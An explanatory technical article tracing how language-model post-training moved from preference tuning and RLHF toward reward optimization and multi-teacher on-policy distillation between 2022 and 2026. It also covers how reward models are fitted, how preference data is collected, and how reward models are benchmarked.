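# From preference tuning to reward optimization in the post-training of foundation models: what changed and why

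## Post-training and how its usual recipe changed, 2022 to 2026

Post-training is all the training a model goes through after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Developers use it to make foundation models, the large general-purpose neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Nathan Lambert, who heads Trillium Labs, worked on several of the open recipes of the period, so he writes about its history as a participant. Developers also tune image and speech generators with these methods, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys them alongside language models, but the focus here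 is on language models.

### Why predicting text does not make an assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1*, the model uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and it generates a passage by repeatedly drawing a token and appending it. Pre-training trains a network to make this prediction well, using trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting network is called the base model.

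Nothing in that procedure rewards answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base then moves on to the governor of Florida and an executive order, and ends up at plant breeders' rights and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which went through post-training, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, calls the objective of predicting the next token of a web page "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

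It is less clear how much post-training adds beyond manner and format. Lambert used to think that the base model already has most of the ability and post-training draws it out. In support, he cites the Allen Institute for AI, which raised its small OLMoE model's average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by redoing the post-training and leaving most of the pre-training alone. He now thinks this view will hold only for light post-training recipes. "Drawing out" is a poor description of post-training once a lab spends as much compute on it as on pre-training.

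### The working vocabulary

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, with the same loss function as in pre-training. The model learns the question-and-answer format and imitates the example answers. It gets no information about which of two acceptable answers is better, or about what to avoid.

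Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies that information. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible answer. In each attempt, or rollout, the policy generates an answer and receives a numerical score, the reward. An update then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a program that checks the result or from a reward model, a network trained to score answers as the judges behind its data would. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of answers, then train the policy to score well on it.

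A policy that pursues a learned score without restraint tends to find text that scores well and reads badly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers the policy itself writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. Suppose only two answers are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that does the same has a divergence of zero, while one that gives them probabilities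 of 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. The number β sets the weight of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Training is on-policy when it uses answers that the current policy has just produced. It is offline when it uses a fixed set of answers, whether they were written by people, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. SFT is offline. Offline training takes less compute because no model has to generate text during training, but the policy gets no feedback on its current mistakes.

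### The recipes in order

InstructGPT set the pattern for post-training in March 2022. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 demonstrations, by Lambert's rounded count. People then compared answers to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their choices. In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the fine-tuned model to score higher.

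Meta kept these ingredients for Llama 2 in July 2023 but repeated them. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes several rounds, each with rejection sampling (generate many answers, keep the best-scoring ones, and fine-tune on those) followed by PPO. Meta used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

In 2024 the open recipes adopted direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes less compute. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with the better one labeled) and needs no separate reward model. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, released in November 2024, with SFT, then DPO, then a short stage of RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on only about 10,000 prompts. In RLVR, an automatic check supplies the score. Meta's Llama 3, released four months earlier, used six rounds of rejection sampling,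 SFT and DPO, with no RL. Although DPO doesn't need a reward model, Meta trained one in every round to pick which answers to keep.

Meanwhile, according to Lambert and Timbers, closed labs were running many stages of RLHF. The evidence for this is weaker than for the open models because the leading companies have not published their full procedures.

DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, made RL the main part of post-training. DeepSeek ran RL directly on a base model and filtered the resulting reasoning into a starting set of more than 100,000 examples. It then ran RL on reasoning problems until the benchmark scores levelled off. It built about 800,000 examples from that model's best outputs for another round of SFT, and finished with an RL stage that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert counts Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among those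 that followed the same plan.

In the 2026 recipe, a lab trains many specialist models, each for a domain such as mathematics, coding or web search, and then merges them into a single model. In January 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first paper to document the merging method that has since spread.

### Merging specialists by distillation

Labs train separate specialists to avoid interference between areas. When mathematics, software and conversation are pooled in one RL run, progress in one area can make the model worse in another. Training the areas in sequence can also cause losses. In a small case reported in *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering got worse at mathematics during the last stage. Training specialists separately also lets teams work at the same time, and a failed run in one area does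 not delay the rest.

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), the method Ma and colleagues describe, has three stages:

1. The lab fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of examples. The result is the starting point for every specialist and for the final model.
2. For each area the lab trains a specialist with whatever kind of RL suits it, such as answer checking for mathematics or running code in a sandbox for software. It then freezes the specialists, which become the teachers.
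3. The student, which starts again from the first-stage model, answers prompts from all areas. A router sends each answer to the teacher for that area. The teacher writes nothing; it computes the probability it would have given each token of the student's answer, and the update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

In the simplest implementation, the training signal for the token y_t at position t is

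$$A_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the signal is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ +0.59, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher would have given it only 0.1, the signal is ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61, and the token becomes less likely. Ordinary RL usually gives one score to a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens, so the algorithm has to infer which tokens mattered. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), replacing that comparison with the expression above takes one line of code.

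Averaged over the student's own answers, the signal is the negative KL divergence between student and teacher. Training therefore minimizes the same quantity that RLHF uses to keep a model close to its starting point, but measures it against a specialist teacher instead of the starting model.

DeepSeek used a more computationally demanding variant. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that estimating the divergence between student and teacher from only the token the student sampled gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. DeepSeek instead compared the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, more than 100,000 tokens, at every position. For V3.2, in December 2025, it had trained six specialists, merged them by SFT on their outputs, and then run one mixed RL stage. For V4 it trained more than ten specialists, and distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed RL stage. Every specialist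 still goes through RL.

To test how well merging works, Ma and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, using a scale on which 0 is the model before specialization and 1 is the specialist in each area. Their method scored 0.937, mixed RL 0.882, SFT on the specialists' outputs 0.824 and training in sequence 0.775. Averaging the specialists' weights scored 0.328, but a better way of combining weights scored 0.857. The scale makes the gap between the top two methods look larger than it is in plain accuracy, where their method leads mixed RL by 1.6 percentage points on software engineering, about 1.1 on instruction following and under 0.2 on mathematics. The saving in samples is more striking. In instruction following and software engineering, the student trained with their method levelled off near its teachers after 25,000 to 30,000 samples each, while mixed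 RL needed 150,000 or more.

Results on a full-sized model are more uneven. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, compares the merged model with the best teacher on twelve benchmarks. The merged model matches or beats the teacher on eight, including the AIME 2025 mathematics contest (94.1 against 93.9). It scores 6.3 points below the teacher on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and the student's score on a creative-writing test fell from 90.1 before the merge to 86.2 after it. Ma and colleagues, writing about the same model in June, list seven benchmarks, which don't include these two.

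*Open-MOPD* (2026) sent every prompt to the right teacher and still found that its 3-billion-parameter student absorbed some areas much better than others. One reason is that the loss is summed over tokens, so an area with long answers takes a larger share of the training than its number of prompts would suggest. Training a student only to imitate its teachers also does little to help it surpass them. Xiaomi addressed this by adding an ordinary outcome reward to the distillation signal. Upstage instead used the divergence as the entire objective when it merged twelve specialists, according to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

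Several other developers also adopted on-policy distillation. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, from three different developers, among the adopters, and Lambert also counts OpenAI's latest GPT models. Reflection AI, an American company, used the method to merge the experts behind its open model Beam. Adoption is still partial, and Lambert judges that labs are "far from unanimous". For MAI-Thinking-1, in June 2026, Microsoft trained three specialists with RL, combined them by SFT on their written reasoning and finished with another RL run, which is closer to DeepSeek-R1's recipe. Moonshot's January report on Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention on-policy distillation, but six months later the company used it with nine teachers for Kimi K3. GLM-5 went through three stages of RL before distillation.

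### What changed

InstructGPT already trained an explicit reward model in 2022, as the second of its three steps, contrary to the common account that RLHF gave way to explicit reward modelling. DPO later removed the reward model from many open recipes. Subsequent recipes went back to optimizing a reward, which by then came from other sources as well as human comparisons.

Between 2022 and 2026, developers changed where the reward comes from, how much optimization they do, and whether the policy trains on fresh answers. These choices are separate, though discussions of "moving beyond RLHF" often conflate them. A lab can use automatic checks to label a fixed set of answer pairs, or run very long RL against a reward model trained on human preferences. Meta sampled new answers in every round of Llama 3's post-training without using RL.

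| Recipe | Where the signal comes from | Fresh or fixed answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Demonstrations, then a reward model fitted to human comparisons | Fresh in the RL step |
| Llama 3, 2024 | A reward model used as a filter, and preference pairs | New each round, fixed within it |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | Preference pairs, then automatic checks | Fixed pairs, then fresh answers |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Automatic checks, with preference reward models in the last stage | Fresh in the RL stages |
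| MiMo-V2-Flash, 2026 | Checks and rubric-based judges for the specialists, the specialists' probabilities for the student | Fresh after SFT |

Human judgement has a smaller role in the later rows, but it is still used. For V4, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with a language model that judges outputs against written criteria, but still needed a small, varied set of human annotations.

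The amount of optimization changed most. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported that labs still spent little on RL compared with pre-training. In January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. A SemiAnalysis estimate, reproduced in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), shows pre-training falling from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, and outsiders cannot check either company's accounts.

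Published figures for single models are firmer. Lambert compares RL with pre-training in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. DeepSeek-R1's RL took 0.14 million GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.66 million used to pre-train its base model. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 processors for just under four weeks, then ran RL on 10,500 for four weeks, so RL took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pre-training. For Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, Lambert puts the ratio at about four, but he had to estimate the number of processors used in pre-training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam's RL run produced over 100 million rollouts and that scores were still rising with more RL compute.

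Lambert cautions that comparing GPU-hours ignores how much of the processors' capacity is used. In RL, they spend much of their time sampling answers, which uses less of that capacity than pre-training does, so RL's share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of the hours. GPU-hours also exclude the CPUs that run sandboxes, which pre-training barely needs. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that, by the company's figures, Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes for Beam, including evaluations and experiments, on a fleet that peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs.

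## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model

People cannot read and score every answer a policy writes during RL, so the reward model has to stand in for them. Building one takes five steps:

1. Choose prompts that resemble what users will ask.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from a model.
3. Have people rank the answers.
4. Split each ranking into pairs, with one preferred and one rejected answer in each.
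5. Train a network to give the preferred answer the higher score.

The steps were the same in 2022 and 2026, although a language model now often takes the place of the people in step 3.

### How OpenAI labeled the data for InstructGPT

OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on its Playground web page. It removed near-duplicates, filtered out prompts with personal information, and kept at most 200 prompts per user. About 45.6% of the reward model's prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a short story, and over 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

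About 40 contractors did the labeling. OpenAI chose them with a screening test, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the customer wanted. When labeling the training data, they put helpfulness first if it conflicted with avoiding harm. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the reward model learned a different priority from the one used to judge the finished product.

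For each of the 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, and the whole set yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. Ranking nine answers takes much less time than making 36 separate comparisons, but the resulting pairs overlap. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step solved this and also saved computation, because the network then processed each answer only once.

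*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Labelers in a separate group, whose judgments OpenAI did not use for training, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. To test whether the reward model could predict the choices of new people, OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by labelers in the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for labelers it had trained on. The drop was small, but the labelers in the fifth group had passed the same screening test as the others.

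At 69.6%, OpenAI's reward model was somewhere between 3 and 14 percentage points short of the best possible result, depending on how the labelers' disagreement was spread across the pairs. If they split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them would agree about 73% of the time, and a perfect scorer would predict 84% of their choices. If they were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree about as often, but no scorer could predict more than 73% of their choices.

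### Why comparisons

Reward functions for some tasks are hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a robot can score well on a rough approximation without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead had people compare pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Each comparison took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is also hard to specify in a reward function.

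The demonstrations used in SFT have a different limitation, which is that people can often recognize a good answer they could not have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, add that qualities such as tone and creativity are hard to capture in one "correct" answer.

The case against ratings is weaker. A rating carries more information than a comparison, but people use scales differently, and one person's 4 may be another's 3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits comparisons with less bias and inconsistency, and concedes that each one conveys little. In machine translation the advantage went the other way. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports that five-point ratings were more reliable than pairwise judgments, with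 a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 against 0.39. (This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.)

The format also affects what people prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares people's ratings of answers shown side by side and one at a time. The two sets of ratings were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because people pay attention to different qualities when they see two answers together. It isn't obvious which set is closer to what people want.

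Comparisons still became standard. Labelers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but before training, developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred. For Llama 2, Meta trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the preference was stronger. It dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the models grew, according to Lambert's *Lecture 2*.

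### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\left(r(A)-r(B)\right)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

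Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. This means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected answer and θ the network's parameters. The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher, and large when it scores much lower.

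Suppose 100 judges compare answers A and B, and 73 pick A. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of picking A is 0.73, which requires A's score to exceed B's by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. With a gap of 0 the average loss is 0.69, and at 0.99 it falls to 0.58. Widening the gap to 3 raises it to 0.86, because the model then assigns a very low probability to each of the 27 votes for B.

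Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the loss, since the gap stays at 0.99. A score of 4 therefore doesn't show that an answer is good, only that the reward model ranks it above an answer to the same prompt that scored 3. Because labelers never compare answers to different prompts, the loss also doesn't determine how scores for different prompts relate. Before starting RL, OpenAI chose a zero point for InstructGPT's reward model by shifting its scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

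The formula also treats disagreement as a small difference in quality. A gap of 0.99 could mean that everyone finds A slightly better and some judges make mistakes, or that 73 people strongly prefer A and 27 strongly prefer B. The distinction matters when groups of people want different things.

If all 100 judges prefer A to B, widening the reward gap between A and B always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that a judge chooses at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

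The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps between their scores add up, so A should beat C 88% of the time. Real judgments may not follow this pattern. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature".

The scorer is usually a converted language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, the rest of the network condenses the prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and the score is a weighted sum of that list. Fitting only the weights in that sum would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two answers' lists, but in practice developers train the whole network. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the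 policy had 175 billion, because OpenAI found that training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

### Human or AI labelers

Human comparisons are expensive and slow to arrange. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor that costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a new batch each week. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches, while the labelers are still learning what the developers want. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

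In some domains, developers can build preference pairs without anyone judging the responses. For a mathematics problem, a correct solution can be the preferred answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. For instructions such as "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can prompt a model once with the constraint and once without it, then pair the two responses.

For everything else, a language model can do the labeling. Anthropic introduced RL from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI, a method for training harmless assistants. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI labels directly with human ones. They showed Google's PaLM 2 Large two answers, labeled 1 and 2, and read off the probability it gave to each of those digits as its choice. A label could therefore be 60 to 40 instead of all or nothing. They presented each pair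 in both orders and averaged the results, because the position of an answer affected the model's choice. Then they fitted one reward model to the AI labels and another to human labels, and trained a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model against each. Human evaluators judged the outcome:

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels | SFT only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries preferred to those of the SFT model | 71% | 73% | – |
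| Helpful dialogue preferred to that of the SFT model | 63% | 64% | – |
| Answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

The differences between AI and human labels in the first two rows are not statistically significant, but the advantage of AI labels on harmlessness is. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling. Mixing the two did not improve on human labels alone.

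With the best prompt, the AI labels matched human choices on 78% of the pairs of summaries. People agree with each other on such summaries 73–77% of the time, but the comparison favors the AI because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeler had been confident. The best agreement was 69% on helpful dialogue and 72% on harmless dialogue. Agreement also depended on the labeler's size, with the smallest PaLM 2 model matching only 63% of human choices on summaries.

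These experiments show that AI labels can replace human ones for a small policy on three fairly simple tasks. But AI labels also pass the judge's biases on to the policy. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) lists preferences for answers from the judge's own model family, for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. Developers can counter these by using judges from other families, correcting for length and changing the order of the answers. Lambert notes that the leading labs do not disclose the balance between human and AI preference data in their latest models, so how far they rely on AI labels is unknown.

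### Whose answers to compare

Labelers can compare answers from the policy itself or from other models, and the trade-off is much like the one between on-policy and offline training. Stronger models often write better answers, but the policy might never write anything like them. The policy's own answers avoid this mismatch, though Song warns that poor ones can make training unstable.

Even comparisons of the policy's own answers go out of date. RL changes how the policy writes, so its answers gradually become less like the ones labelers saw. Lee and colleagues say the reward model becomes "stale". Developers can collect new comparisons from the updated policy and refit the reward model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected some comparisons of answers from models already trained with RL, but most were of answers from supervised models. Meta gathered its comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

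The source of the comparisons has a large effect on accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models on comparisons from different sources. One trained only on the policy's own answers correctly ranked 66.0% of pairs written by that policy and 63.0% of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. One trained only on UltraFeedback correctly ranked 58.7% of the policy's pairs and 76.2% of UltraFeedback's. A developer who tested both on UltraFeedback would choose the second, even though it is less accurate on the answers it will score during RL.

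### One score or several

If labelers tend to prefer thorough answers to concise ones, a reward model that gives a single score learns that preference, and the developer cannot adjust it separately. With a score for each quality, the developer can see the trade-off and adjust it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset supports this kind of scoring, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Meta used a simple version for Llama 2, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. RL still requires one number for each answer, so someone has to decide how to combine the scores.

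OpenAI's labelers also recorded whether an answer followed the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice. OpenAI used these labels for evaluation and fitted the reward model to the rankings alone.

Developers can also score parts of an answer. Some reward models score each step of the reasoning in mathematics and code, and others score single sentences or claims in open-ended writing. Song argues that one overall judgment is enough for a short task but not for a long answer, where some parts may be good and others wrong.

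### Testing a reward model before using it

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so it helps to test the reward model first. The obvious test is accuracy, or how often the reward model scores the better answer higher in pairs where the better answer is known. *RewardBench* (2024) measured this for chat, reasoning and safety, and became the most widely used test. Within months, however, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

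*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions from real users, which makes it less likely that a reward model has trained on them. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of the 50% it would give with two answers. The test covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth part, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. Scores were about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The top model averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

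Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict how well reward models perform in use. They began with best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

The link between RewardBench 2 scores and performance after RL was much weaker. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tülu 3 SFT model against 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised that average to about 60.3, the level of the comparable DPO model. The benchmark was therefore useful for ruling out the worst reward models, but not for distinguishing decent ones from good ones.

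Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all. Their developers had built them on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, while the policy came from Tülu 3's SFT stage. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in RL. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

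### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-n selection depends only on which answer ranks first, while RL also depends on how far apart the scores are. If all the answers score nearly the same, the scores provide almost no training signal for an RL update.

Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt:

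$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y')]\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose a policy writes answer A half the time and answer B half the time, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.5 and −0.5, for a variance of 0.25. Another scores them 0.01 and −0.01, for a variance of 0.0001. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. The second variance is 2,500 times smaller, so this minimum time is about 14 times longer.

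In this small example, multiplying the second model's scores by 50 would solve the problem. Rescaling helps less when a reward model gives widely different scores to answers the policy almost never writes and similar scores to the ones it does write. For the same reason, a policy can learn slowly from a reward model that works well for another policy.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against their reward models, using an existing high-quality reward model as a proxy for true human preferences. They also included a reward model that always ranked answers correctly but scored them very close together. The "true" reward rose much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.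 These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the one built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. But with longer training against a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. The reward model's accuracy matters more the longer training continues, because its errors have more time to affect the policy.

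### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer tests cover cases that short, general-purpose chat questions leave out. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) uses answers that a judge has to assess as whole documents. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, it also checks whether a reward model is sensitive to an answer's length and to where an error occurs.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on research reports, most of them 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. It has 331 sets of two, three or four reports on the same question. Within each set the lengths differ by no more than 10%, so a reward model cannot succeed by choosing the longest. General language models acting as judges did best, with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaging 78.9%. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a score, reached 63.8%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model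 scored 61.6%, although it had led RewardBench 2 with 84.1%. The judges also did better when they compared reports than when they scored them one at a time. Part of the judges' lead over conventional reward models may come from the labeling, because language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the reports first and people then checked the results.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on individual tastes, using 2,830 pairs in which both answers are good but only one meets a particular user's criteria. Human annotators gave the rejected answers at least 4.3 out of 5 on average for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for fit with the user's wishes. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic. In the main test, though, the reward models received only the question and the answers,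 with no information about the user, so they could do better than chance only where the user's wishes overlapped with what people in general prefer, or where the rejected answer was also slightly worse in other ways.

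## Training a model against a learned reward

Once a developer has a reward model, the next step is to train the policy to write answers that score well on it. The objective to maximize is still the average reward minus the KL penalty. For a prompt x, it can also be written as a single average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

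In the second form, the penalty lowers each answer's score according to how much more probable the answer has become. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, that answer's score drops by β ln 10, or about 2.3β.

With β at zero, the best policy would write the highest-scoring answer every time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep trying varied answers and keeps those answers similar to the ones the reward model saw in training. Lambert notes that the policy in classical RL usually starts as a random network, while in RLHF it starts with many abilities that unrestrained optimization can damage.

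### The ideal policy

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, multiply each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

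$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model writes answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. At β = 1, A's weight stays at 0.8 and B's becomes 0.2 × 2.72 ≈ 0.54. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. At β = 0.25, the multiplier for B is e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and the probabilities become about 0.07 for A and 0.93 for B.

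Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a β that keeps the trained model close to the reference model under one reward model may let it move much further under another whose scores are more spread out. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect. Because the formula multiplies the old probabilities, an answer that the reference model almost never writes needs a very large reward to become common. At β = 0.25, a reward of 1 raises a probability of one in a billion to about 55 in a billion if the other answers get 0.

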